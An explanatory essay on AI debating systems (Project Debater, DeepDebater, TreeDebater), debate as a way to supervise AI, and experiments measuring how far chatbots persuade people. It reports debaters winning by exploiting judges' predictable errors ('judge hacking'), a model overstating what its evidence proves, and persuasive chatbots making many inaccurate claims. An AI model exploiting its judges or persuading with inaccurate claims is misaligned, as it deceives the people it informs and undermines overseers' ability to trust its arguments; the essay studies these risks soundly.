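# AI debaters: whether language-model debating systems argue well enough to be trusted, and how to judge their transparency

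## What an AI debater is and what trusting one would mean

An AI debater is a computer program that argues an assigned side of a disputed question over several speeches and answers an opponent, while people or other programs judge who did better. The best-known early example is Project Debater, which IBM researchers began in 2012. In San Francisco on 11 February 2019, it argued that "we should subsidise preschool" against Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 World Universities Debating Championships. Each side had fifteen minutes to prepare. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* puts the audience at about 800. Audience members voted before and after the debate, and the winner was the side that gained more votes. Support for Natarajan's side rose from 13 to 30 percent, so he won. However, Synced (2019) reported that almost 60 percent of the audience said the machine had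 enriched their knowledge of the subject, compared with 20 percent for Natarajan.

### The demand for transparency

Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021), in *An autonomous debating system*, described the machine in the journal Nature in March 2021. A month later the journal's editors responded with an editorial, "Am I arguing with a machine?". They were looking ahead to better systems. Reason's *Humans Defeat A.I. in Debate. For Now*, a magazine report on the project, quotes their forecast that such programs would one day have stronger oratory and "recourse to emotive appeals". Both, the editors added, win more converts than facts and logic do, "especially for false claims". They asked for four things:

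- People should know that they are facing a machine.
- People should know that the machine is trying to persuade them.
- Someone must be traceable and answerable for the system.
- Systems might go through trials before release, as new drugs do.

People can know they are talking to a machine without knowing what it is for. A shopper may know that a website's assistant is software but not that it is meant to sell the more expensive product. Answerability concerns the people behind the program, since a program cannot pay damages or apologise in any useful sense. Only the drug-style trial could provide evidence about whether the arguments are any good, depending on what the trial measured.

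Reason also reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Nature that people have a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine, especially one that is trying to influence them. The magazine itself went further, arguing that makers who hide the fact that people are dealing with a machine should be liable for any harm it does. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) later told a US Senate subcommittee that this right should be "absolute". He also broadened the comparison with drugs, noting that providers of nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and even sandwiches have to show that their products meet safety criteria before selling them. He accepted that a provider who cannot show this cannot sell the product.

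IBM's researchers had already made much of their work public. *Project Debater APIs* (Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues, 2021) reports more than 50 papers on the system's components and many datasets released to academics. The researchers also offered twelve services free for academic use to anyone who asked for an API key, a kind of password that lets one program call another. An IBM conference tutorial, *Advances in Debating Technologies* (2021), covered how the components work together, a topic its presenters found largely missing from the academic literature. Slonim and colleagues published a full transcript of the preschool debate, with notes on what the system was doing at each point. They also mention that the machine's greeting to its opponent was scripted and that the audience knew this.

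Most of this makes the system open to researchers. With a key, a linguist could test how reliably the software distinguishes arguments for a policy from arguments against it. But none of the twelve services does what the machine did when it listened to Natarajan and picked a reply. And a dataset would have been little help to a spectator who wanted to check a statistic before voting.

### Language models, retrieval and the terms of debate

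Project Debater built its speeches largely out of sentences from newspaper articles and passages that people had written or edited for it in advance. Most current debaters are language models, which are programs that estimate how likely any sequence of words is. In Russell's example, "happy birthday" is very common and "happy under" is very rare. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. A model that uses only the previous three words produces roughly grammatical nonsense. Russell wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT used about 3,000 and could produce logical arguments several paragraphs long. Today's models use far more.

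Developers then train the model further on sample conversations. After that, people rank its answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. This last step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A language model learns from text in which people argue for almost every position, so the same model can argue either side. Russell worried that a model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. Debate organisers, however, want this flexibility, and they can turn a model into a debater with little more than written instructions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a set of rules and one of two statements to defend. The model then took three turns, of at most 100 words each, against a second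 copy of itself defending the other statement.

A model working alone writes from what it learned in training, and it may invent its sources. Russell describes a medical researcher who asked ChatGPT to summarize how common opioid-related adverse events are. The summary was believable and cited four references, but three did not support its figures and the fourth did not exist.

With retrieval, a search component looks through a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's instructions before the model writes its speech. *Knowing Ourselves Through Others* (2025) describes a version simple enough for high-school students to adapt. Each team wrote a file of debating rules and another giving the speaker's background, values and way of talking. They also collected documents supporting both sides of questions such as whether elderly drivers should surrender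 their licences at a certain age. The personality file affects how trustworthy the speaker sounds, while the documents affect which claims it can support. A reader can in principle find those documents, though a real document doesn't guarantee that the speech uses it fairly.

Some of the vocabulary comes from competitive debating. The motion is the statement that one side defends and the other attacks. The judge is whoever reads or hears the debate and decides, who could be an audience of 800, one person at a screen, or another language model. Much of the research on debating models replaces the motion with a question that has one correct answer, so that the experimenter can count how often the judge chooses it. A motion such as "preschool should be subsidized" has no known correct answer to check the judge's decision against.

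The instructions to the judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) show the usual form of an AI debate. Two debaters each receive an answer and argue for it over a fixed number of rounds. The judge reads the transcript, names a winner and gives its confidence as a percentage. The judge sees the question but not the background text that the debate is about.

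That last rule creates an information gap, meaning that the debaters can see material the judge cannot. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used science-fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted, which were highlighted to show that the wording was genuine. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters a turn, so the two together could reveal at most about 1.8 percent of an average story in one round. The gap imitates a future in which a system has information its supervisor lacks. Carro and colleagues used no information gap and relied instead on the debaters being more capable than the judges.

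Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy, the usual comparison for debate. A single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions, with no opponent. The adviser is randomly assigned the right or wrong answer and gets twice the space per turn, so that a round contains as much argument as a round of debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of training by human feedback, where people who cannot tell true answers from false ones reward whatever sounds true. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

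### Its word, its arguments, or the result

"Trusting an AI debater" could mean at least three things.

One way to trust a debater is to take its word, believing a statement because the system made it, as people believe a doctor who tells them a mole is harmless. This is odd with a debater because its statements are mostly evidence of which side it was assigned. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the same model defended both the true statement and the false one, so a listener who took its word would have to believe both. A listener might still take its word on smaller points, such as whether a quotation is accurate, but Michael and colleagues made even that unnecessary by having their software certify the quotations.

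Trusting an AI debater's arguments means accepting a conclusion because the reasons for it hold up, whether or not the debater is honest. Zhang and colleagues describe a strict version of this, which they call verifiability without transparency. Suppose a model produces a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If there is a conflict anywhere, that check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, however the model behaves. With twenty requirements and a single conflict, one check will miss it nineteen times out of twenty, so one pass is weak evidence that the schedule has no conflicts. The organiser keeps checking, rejects the schedule at the first failure, and accepts it only when the accumulated passes cross a threshold fixed in advance.

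Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim then stays below a chosen level, whatever strategy the model uses. The proof requires known limits on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. It also requires a claim that is definitely true or false, which the preschool motion hardly is. Project Debater's supporting claim that preschools help to lower crime comes closer, though it is harder to check than a room booking.

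The third thing one can trust is the outcome of a contest between two such systems, even without trusting either system at all. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. Each therefore has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and the hope is that this lets the judge reach correct answers to questions far beyond the judge's own ability.

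This kind of trust covers only the verdict. A debater with the right answer can win on a bad argument, so anyone who repeats the winning argument is trusting more than the debate can support. Michael and colleagues gave each debater a score of log₂(p), where p is the final probability the judge assigned to that debater's answer. A debater scores −1 if the judge ends at 50 percent and 0 if the judge ends certain of that answer. Truth and the quality of the reasoning can affect the score only by influencing the judge.

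### The argument for trust

Three properties of a debate are easy to run together. Persuasiveness is how far an argument moves people's stated views or actions, or how persuasive they rate it. Argumentative strength is how well the claims are supported, stay consistent and survive objections, whether or not anyone budges. Truth-tracking is the tendency of a debate to leave the judge with the correct answer. An argument for trusting AI debaters has to get from the first of these to the other two, and it takes five premises to do it:

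1. The system wins people over.
2. It does so because its arguments are strong.
3. Between able advocates, the true side has the advantage.
4. Human judges can use that advantage.
5. Judges can see enough of who speaks, on what evidence and for what reasons to check.

Therefore, the system's arguments deserve trust.

A before-and-after vote like the one in San Francisco measures whether a system wins people over, and little else. The second premise is there because people also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the quality of an argument, such as the emotive appeals that worried Nature's editors.

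Irving and colleagues' central claim is that the true side has an advantage or, in their words, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They add that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter. Policy motions have no answer key, so for them "the true side" has to mean something weaker, perhaps the side with the better-supported case once everything relevant has been considered.

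A debater may refute a lie well and still fail to persuade a judge who misses the refutation or preferred the lie from the start. This is why there is a separate premise about human judges. That premise typically fails through judge exploitation, which Carro and colleagues call judge hacking. The debater wins by taking advantage of the judge's predictable errors rather than on the merits.

The last premise includes what Nature's editors wanted people to know and requires more. "Who speaks" covers the machine, its purpose and the people answerable for it. "On what evidence" requires traceable evidence, meaning evidence whose source, wording and context a reader can find and check. "For what reasons", read most strictly, requires faithful explanation, meaning that the stated reason matches what produced the output. Zhang and colleagues warn that an explanation can be plausible without being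 faithful, so their method checks only the answer's consequences or support, not how the model reached the answer.

How much a judge needs to see therefore depends on the claim. The conference organiser needs the schedule and the room records, but doesn't need to know anything about the model's internals. A judge who hears that the research favours preschool subsidies needs to know which studies the debater found and left out.

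## How debating systems are built and how their makers tested them

The first premise of the argument for trust is that the system persuades people, which builders have measured in very different ways. Project Debater assembled existing text, whereas DeepDebater, which appeared in November 2025, uses teams of language models to write speeches around quotations from a library of debate evidence. TreeDebater, from May 2025, also uses language models, but its makers focused on how a debater decides what to argue next.

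### Project Debater

Slonim and colleagues thought it implausible that a single model could handle a whole debate, so they split the job among four modules.

The first module did argument mining, which means searching text for sentences that argue for or against something. It used about 400 million newspaper articles from 2011 to 2018. Before any debate, software split the articles into sentences and indexed each one by its words, the people and organisations it mentioned, and the Wikipedia topics it touched on. Once the system had a motion, it queried this index, and neural networks ranked the results by how likely each sentence was to contain a relevant argument. The module looked for claims, which are short statements with a clear stance on the motion, and evidence, which means single sentences that give some indication of whether a claim is true rather than merely asserting it. Another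 component then worked out which side each sentence helped.

The search also covered related topics. For a motion about the two-party system in the United States, it might look for arguments about multi-party systems. It also collected the other side's arguments so that the debating system could prepare replies.

The second module was a store of general arguments that turn up in many debates, such as the argument that banning something can create a black market. People wrote these texts, or edited them after software had extracted them, and grouped them by theme. In *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Slonim explained to the podcast host Amer that matching keywords would not be enough to select suitable arguments. A ban on alcohol might create a black market, but a ban on internet cookies would not. So a classifier first decided which themes fitted the motion.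 The store also supplied quotations, analogies and ways of framing the issue.

Before the opponent spoke, the rebuttal module listed claims that the opponent might make, with a prepared reply to each. Speech recognition then turned the opponent's speech into text, and the module checked which of the listed claims were in it. The module also had stock replies to common words such as "harmful". An argument that was not on the list and contained none of those words would go unanswered. This may have happened to Natarajan's main point. He said several times that governments have limited budgets, and TechTarget's *IBM's Project Debater loses debate but shows off AI prowess* (2019) reports that the machine largely failed to address it.

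The last module assembled the speech by rule. It removed near-duplicates, grouped the remaining arguments by meaning and found a theme for each group, such as "poverty". Then it chose a varied set of good arguments, smoothed the wording and filled in a fixed template, paragraph by paragraph. Over all the speeches on 78 test motions, the text came from these sources:

| Source of the text | Share of the words |
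|---|---|
| Sentences mined from newspapers | 41.8% |
| The store of general arguments | 27.0% |
| Stock phrases | 17.6% |
| Rebuttals | 11.3% |
| Opposing claims that the rebuttals answer | 2.4% |

Less than a seventh of Project Debater's text dealt with what the opponent had said. The system mostly produced prepared speeches and had a limited ability to reply.

Slonim and colleagues tested the opening speeches first. For each of 78 motions, they collected up to nine speeches: one from Project Debater, others from rival software, some assembled from arguments that people had written or vetted, and two by expert human debaters. Fifteen raters read each speech without knowing its source and scored from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. Project Debater outscored everything except the human experts, who scored significantly higher. Some of the rival speeches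 came from GPT-2, a 2019 language model far weaker than those in use today, so that comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

A second test came closer to a debate. Twenty raters read an opening speech by the machine, an opposing speech by a human expert, and a second speech by the machine that was supposed to include a rebuttal. They scored whether the first speaker was giving "a decent performance". The machine averaged above the neutral score of 3 on 75 of the 78 motions, and at least 4 on 50 of them.

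Those scores are good, but the question was easy, because a debater can be decent and still lose badly. The human expert had also recorded the opposing speech in answer to a different person's opening, so the machine never had to defend its own opening against someone who had heard it. No human debater took the machine's role for comparison. Slonim and colleagues included two controls, one of which is informative. When they replaced the machine's second speech with one it had written for another motion, the score fell significantly, which suggests the raters were at least checking that the speech was about the right subject.

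The researchers also ran the system on 36 new motions, to check that they had not tuned it to the original 78, and studied its errors. The most common small errors were arguing for the wrong side, drifting off topic and using sentences that made no sense out of context. Some errors spoiled whole speeches. On a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination, the system offered arguments about livestock. On a motion against subsidising athletes, it talked at length about athletes' health problems and only partly addressed whether to subsidise them.

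The lowest-scoring speeches were also short, averaging 793 words per motion, compared with 1,496 in the highest-scoring group. Slonim and colleagues attribute this to the several strict confidence checks a sentence had to pass before it could go into a speech. Raters may also simply prefer a debater who uses all the available time.

### What the 2019 vote measured

A live audience vote is harder to interpret than the ratings, though it looks like a more realistic test. In San Francisco, support for Natarajan's side rose 17 points, from 13 to 30 percent, while support for the machine's side fell 17 points, from 79 to 62 percent, according to Felix's *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019). Before the debate, 8 percent were undecided.

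The two 17s are the same shift, counted once as one side's loss and once as the other's gain. VentureBeat (2019) misread them to mean that each side had changed the minds of 17 percent of the audience, and reported an apparent draw.

Slonim and colleagues object to the measure because the two sides started with such unequal support. The machine already had 79 percent of the audience on its side and only 21 percent left to convince, while Natarajan had 87 percent left to convince.

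The totals also don't show which voters changed sides. Suppose each debater had won over a quarter of the other side's supporters, and the undecided had stayed undecided. Natarajan would have taken 19.75 points from the machine's side, and the machine would have taken 3.25 points from his. The final vote would have been 62.5 to 29.5, within half a point of the real result. The vote is therefore consistent with two equally persuasive debaters, but also with the machine persuading nobody and Natarajan winning over a little more than a fifth of its supporters.

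Records of how each audience member's vote changed would settle the matter. Intelligence Squared US, which co-sponsored the debate, has kept such records for its own debates since 2012. *Winning a Debate* analyzed 88 of those debates and found six in which the official loser had converted a larger share of both the opposing camp and the undecided than the official winner had. In one of the six, a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, the side arguing that they are began with 57 percent of the vote and lost a point, while its opponents gained ten. The losing side had converted over 44 percent of the people who started out against it, and its opponents had converted only 26 percent of its supporters, but the losing side had far fewer people to convert.

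The same analysis includes seven debates in which the side for the motion started with at least 60 percent, as the machine's side did, and that side lost six of them. Seven debates are not many, and there is some reason to doubt that the pattern is general. In *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, Drutman (2016) looked at 119 debates and found that popular positions tended to lose support, but mostly on science and technology. The connection was much weaker on economic and political motions, which would include preschool subsidies. The arithmetic of the quarter-each example holds with or without this pattern, as long as one side starts with many more supporters.

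Audience votes still have some value. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016) compared the votes in 108 debates with the laughter and applause each side received, and found that they were related. But 30 percent of those debates were close, with the two sides' changes in support differing by less than 10 percent.

The number of voters and who they were also matter. Government Technology reports that 416 people in San Francisco voted both before and after, so the 17 points come to about 71 people. The voters were attending IBM's own conference, and the Los Angeles Times' *IBM artificial intelligence system debates a human and loses* (2019) describes the crowd as journalists, technology insiders and software engineers. Project Debater's best result was winning a debate on telemedicine in which, Amer reports, only nine people changed their stance.

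But the audience chose the machine by almost three to one when asked who had taught them more. Slonim told Amer that the machine came out ahead on this question in almost all its debates with people. The two answers are compatible, because a listener could learn a good deal about the benefits of preschool and still agree with Natarajan that the money would do more good elsewhere.

Still, the question measured whether people felt informed, and nobody tested whether they had learned anything true. Slonim also suggested that the machine's figures carry some authority because the audience knows a machine is quoting them. If he is right, part of the machine's lead came from what people assume about machines.

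IBM's researchers had always said that the system's real purpose was to inform people. The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019) reports that Ranit Aharonov, who managed the project, wanted to help people find the key points in large amounts of text and see both sides of a problem. She said after the debate that the question was not whether AI would be better than humans. In November 2019, the software assisted two human teams at the Cambridge Union, a student debating society, as they argued over whether AI would do more harm than good, according to Fortune (2019).

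For the television programme *That's Debatable*, Bar-Haim and colleagues used only some of the system's components. Viewers sent in thousands of arguments on motions such as "It's time to redistribute the wealth". One component sorted the arguments by side, another removed the weak ones, a third grouped the rest into key points and a fourth turned those points into a speech. The key points included some that the programme's expert debaters had not raised.

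Chris Reed, a computer scientist at the University of Dundee, had argued for this kind of use after watching an earlier debate in June 2018. Writing in The Conversation, he called the machine an impressive feat of engineering, but said that its opening speech drifted between topics and that its closing rebuttal sounded increasingly repetitive to him. He wrote that it took no account of its audience and that its handling of argument structure was rudimentary. He concluded that the real value of argument technology would lie outside formal debates, in police incident rooms, intelligence analysis and classrooms, where a system could add information or criticise the reasoning of the people making the decision.

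Reed also thought that machines were far from out-debating people. Randomised persuasion trials with newer language models have since put that in doubt, but his main point doesn't depend on it. A system can help a team without winning a debate, by finding arguments the team has missed, which the team can check before relying on them.

### DeepDebater

IBM had designed its debate format for the project. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) instead used policy debate, a popular after-school activity in the United States that already had hundreds of tournaments a year. The affirmative team proposes a specific plan for putting the motion into practice and argues that it will do good. The negative team argues that the plan is a bad idea. Each team gives four speeches and takes part in cross-examinations, and the later speeches must respond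 to every argument in the speech before.

Policy debaters argue from "cards". A card is a direct quotation, often several pages long, from a published source, with the important words highlighted. It comes with a full citation and a tag, which is a one-line summary of what the debater wants the quotation to show. In a sample debate that Roush and colleagues published, one card is a quotation from a 2022 commentary by Marina Caparini, a researcher on organised crime. The claim in its tag is that organised crime causes more deaths than armed conflicts, fuels instability, harms the environment and undermines healthcare.

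DeepDebater searches a database of more than 3 million cards that students have used in real tournaments. It writes each part of a speech with a small team of agents, meaning copies of a language model with different instructions. The work goes in a loop:

1. An agent proposes an argument and writes search queries for it.
2. A keyword search returns cards that match.
3. An agent reads the cards, picks the best one and drafts the argument around it.
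4. A reviewer agent criticises the draft, and the loop starts again.

The loop ends when the reviewer approves or after a set number of rounds. The agents often go through hundreds of cards for a single argument.

The order of work follows the conventions of policy debate. For the first affirmative speech, one team of agents writes the plan. Other teams look for evidence that there is a problem, that nobody is solving it now and that the plan would solve it. Further teams build the "advantages", which each set out the present situation, what the plan would change, what that change would lead to and why the result matters. The negative side's agents then read the finished speech and prepare several attacks. They may argue that the plan falls outside the motion, that it would cause a new disaster, that a different plan would be better, or that the thinking behind it is ethically or philosophically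 wrong. For each of the remaining six speeches, the agents receive the full transcript so far.

A written debate costs one to three dollars to produce. The evidence cards stop in 2022, so Roush and colleagues instruct the agents to act as if it were still 2022.

Roush and colleagues first had five debate coaches compare three advantages by DeepDebater with three by human debaters on the same topic. The coaches all had more than ten years' coaching experience and did not know which arguments were which. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the system 4.32 for quality and the humans 3.65, with 4.45 and 3.98 for factual accuracy, and 4.81 and 4.05 for faithfulness, meaning how well the tag summed up the quotation. The researchers ran the comparison three times to see how much the scores varied.

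The experienced coaches' preference for the machine's work is encouraging, but comparing three of its arguments with three human ones is a very small sample. The researchers picked the human arguments at random from a database of school and college debating, so the test compared the system with ordinary tournament material, which is a lower standard than the best debaters would set.

In the second test, DeepDebater argued ten simulated debates against a human-written first affirmative speech and ten against a human-written first negative speech. Google's Gemini model read the transcripts and chose the winners. DeepDebater won nine of the first ten debates and eight of the second ten, or 85 percent overall.

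With 20 debates, a win rate of 85 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 64 to 95 percent. A bigger problem is that the human contribution was a written speech, and no person was there to hear the system's attack and answer it. Roush and colleagues don't explain where the human side's later speeches came from. This test therefore doesn't show whether DeepDebater can beat a good human team.

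The judge was also a language model. Roush and colleagues acknowledge that model judges may favour a familiar format or a style like their own. To check, they gave the same 20 transcripts to two other models. Anthropic's Claude gave the system 80 percent of the wins and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave it 83 percent.

The last figure cannot be right as it stands, because 16 wins out of 20 is 80 percent and 17 is 85 percent. The figures for agreement between the judges have the same problem. Roush and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. If Gemini awarded the system 17 wins and Claude awarded it 16, they must have disagreed on an odd number of debates. One disagreement gives a kappa of about 0.83 and three give about 0.48, but Roush and colleagues report 0.75. Perhaps each judge scored the debates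 several times and the researchers averaged the results, but they don't mention doing so. Even small errors matter here, because with only 20 debates one changed verdict moves the win rate by five percentage points.

None of these tests justifies the word "superpersuasive" in the title. Coaches rated arguments and models picked winners, but no one measured whether ordinary listeners changed their minds. Roush and colleagues note that expert judges' preferences may not match what persuades the public or changes beliefs in the long run. They also acknowledge that competitive debate rewards arguments that are "strategically potent but epistemically fragile", such as unlikely chains of events that end in catastrophe. Elite human debaters use such arguments too. A system that has learned to win at policy debate may therefore have learned some habits that make its arguments worse.

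### TreeDebater

DeepDebater's agents try to answer everything, but a speaker with only four minutes has to leave things out. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to choose what to leave out. The debates follow IBM's format, with four minutes each for an opening and a rebuttal and two for a closing statement. In this scheme, a debater can do four things: propose a new claim, reinforce an old one, attack an opposing claim, or rebut an attack.

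TreeDebater prepares by building "rehearsal trees". At the root of each tree is a main claim that the system might make. The branches below it are counterarguments the opponent might use, below those are replies to the counterarguments, and so on. Each argument gets a basic score for how strongly it supports its own side or damages the argument it answers. The system then works out how well the argument would hold up if the opponent gave the best available reply:

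f_k(x) = f_0(x) − γ · max f_{k−1}(y)

Here f_0(x) is the basic score of argument x, and y stands for each possible reply to it. The system looks ahead k further exchanges. The discount γ makes later replies count for less, since a debater may not continue that line of argument.

Suppose a claim has a basic score of 0.8, the opponent has two possible replies that score 0.6 and 0.3, and γ is 0.5. Looking one step ahead, the system predicts the stronger reply and values the claim at 0.8 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.5. Now suppose the system has an answer to that reply that scores 0.7. Looking two steps ahead, it lowers the reply's value to 0.6 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.25. The opponent's better choice is then the reply that scores 0.3, so the claim's value rises to 0.8 − (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.65.

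The basic scores come from two small language models that Wang and colleagues trained on ratings from Kialo, an online debating site where people had marked how much impact one argument had on another. The models choose among three levels of impact and are right 67 percent of the time for supporting arguments and 72 percent for opposing ones. Wang and colleagues call the final number a strength score, but it is based on ratings of impact. A high score therefore means that people would probably find the argument forceful, not necessarily that it is well supported.

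During the debate, the system keeps two more trees, one for each side's claims. These "debate flow trees" serve the same purpose as a human debater's notes. Each entry records a claim, the arguments for it, whether anyone has attacked it, and how often it has come up.

To choose its next move, TreeDebater uses the flow trees to list its options, such as rebutting a particular attack or reinforcing one of its own claims. For each option, it finds a similar claim in the rehearsal trees and retrieves the prepared arguments with their scores. The number of steps it looks ahead depends on how much of the debate is left. A language model then receives the options, arguments and scores, decides which to use and drafts the speech. Other components simulate an audience and suggest revisions, and a text-to-speech program checks that the speech fits the time limit.

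TreeDebater's rehearsal trees covered more than half of the moves made in the debates. Wang and colleagues also found that in their rebuttals, both TreeDebater and human experts returned to their own earlier claims as well as answering the opponent. Agent4Debate, an older system, mostly answered whatever the other side had just said. When the researchers removed the flow trees, TreeDebater's rebuttals became less varied too.

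People recruited online compared TreeDebater with Agent4Debate, with both systems running on the same underlying model. In one test, they heard a debate up to a certain point and then compared each system's version of the next speech. With Gemini as the underlying model, they preferred TreeDebater's version 45 percent of the time and Agent4Debate's 28 percent, and the rest were ties. With DeepSeek, the figures were 50 and 20 percent. This design avoids many of the problems with the San Francisco vote because both speeches defend the same side at the same point in the debate.

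The other test used whole debates and counted which side gained more votes. Wang and colleagues held each debate twice, swapping the sides, so that neither system benefited from having the easier side. With Gemini, TreeDebater won 46 percent of the debates and Agent4Debate won 13 percent. With DeepSeek, the gap narrowed to 40 percent against 30, and listeners rated Agent4Debate's rebuttals and closing statements slightly more persuasive than TreeDebater's.

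When the systems in the DeepSeek test swapped sides, the same side won on four of the seven motions, whichever system argued for it. Wang and colleagues concluded that when both debaters are reasonably good, listeners go more by their own beliefs about the motion. They had tried to avoid this by choosing motions that two expert debaters considered less divisive. If the side can decide the result even on those motions, a single debate in San Francisco, on a motion that 79 percent of the audience already supported, could show very little about which debater was better.

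These tests were also small, with three listeners for each full debate and only four motions in the Gemini test. The opponent was another program, so the results don't show how TreeDebater would do against a person. The listeners' comments suggest that tastes differ. Some found TreeDebater's emotional tone convincing, but one called its rebuttal "too mean" and preferred the other system's.

### Where the sentences come from

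In Project Debater, each piece of a speech came from an identifiable component, so a developer could trace an odd sentence to a newspaper, the store of general arguments or a stock phrase. When one of the 36 fresh motions they tested produced speeches full of irrelevant material, Slonim and colleagues found that the system had matched the motion to the wrong themes in its store, so they knew which part to fix. An audience could not have traced sentences this way, and knowing that a sentence came from a newspaper does not make it true.

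This kind of tracing covers less of the speech when a language model writes it. TreeDebater's trees record which arguments were available and how they scored, but not why the model chose some of them or worded them as it did. DeepDebater is more traceable because it keeps its quotations word for word, but a language model writes new text around them, including a new tag that the system reads aloud instead of the original.

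DeepDebater used an evidence card from a commentary by Caparini to support a plan for a North American Union modelled on the European one. The commentary describes organised crime as a worldwide threat and argues that fighting it takes international cooperation, but the language model wrote in the speech that her evidence "directly proves the necessity" of the Union. The claim of proof came from the model, though a listener could follow the citation and read what Caparini wrote.

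## How well AI debaters change people's minds

The audience in San Francisco voted before and after one debate, but nobody polled a similar group that had not heard it, so some people might have changed their votes anyway. Persuasion researchers now use a control group to address this problem. They ask people how much they agree with a statement, randomly assign them to a persuasive conversation or one on an unrelated subject, and then ask again.

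Suppose 300 people rate their agreement with "the railways should be publicly owned" on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers split them into three groups, each with an average rating of 40. The first group talks to a chatbot that argues for public ownership, the second to a human who argues for it, and the third to a chatbot about gardening. Afterwards the groups average 55, 51 and 43. The AI's effect is 55 − 43 = 12 percentage points and the human's is 51 − 43 = 8, so the AI's effect is 4 points larger. Comparing the first group with its own starting point would give 15, but that would include the 3 points that the gardening group also moved without any persuasion.

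A 12-point effect is an average shift on the scale, so it does not mean that 12 percent of people changed their minds. Everyone might have moved 12 points, or 12 people in a hundred might have gone from one end of the scale to the other while the rest stayed put. Some researchers instead report how many more people support the policy.

In these experiments, the chatbot usually argues with the person it is trying to persuade. That person raises objections, but no rival advocate points out what the chatbot left out, so the conversations are closer to a consultancy than to a debate between two AI systems.

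### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). In structured online debates, 820 people faced either another person or GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In some debates, the opponent also had personal information about them. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81.7 percent higher than when they debated a person without it.

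Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40 in 100 people had moved towards a human opponent, the odds would be 40 to 60, and raising them by 81.7 percent would mean that about 55 in 100 moved towards GPT-4. Because each condition had only 150 debates, the true increase in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 161 percent. Without the personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3 percent, which is small enough to be due to chance.

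This made personal data look like the important ingredient, but a much larger study found that it mattered little. In work that appeared in Science in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 19 language models talk to 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person. They estimated how much each of these added to the persuasive effect:

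| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |
| Picking each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, in place of "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |

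The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the difference between them came from OpenAI's later training. For the second item in the table, the researchers trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would shift the listener's view. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so an organisation doesn't need the largest models to get a persuasive chatbot.

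Chatbots instructed to provide facts were more persuasive than those instructed to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Many of those claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of them, after confirming that its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent were accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The newer version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one.

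The researchers then estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them, or almost seven, would be inaccurate. The average condition in the study produced about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

It's not clear that the inaccurate claims help persuade people. They may be a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. The researchers tested this by telling one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. But this is weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

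Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instructions to other models in experiments with 19,145 people. The instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7.

These were still large effects compared with ordinary campaigning. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition by about 20 points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted at most a minute, while a typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. Some of the chatbots' advantage may come from the extra attention people gave them.

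### Champions, canvassers and £1,000 prizes

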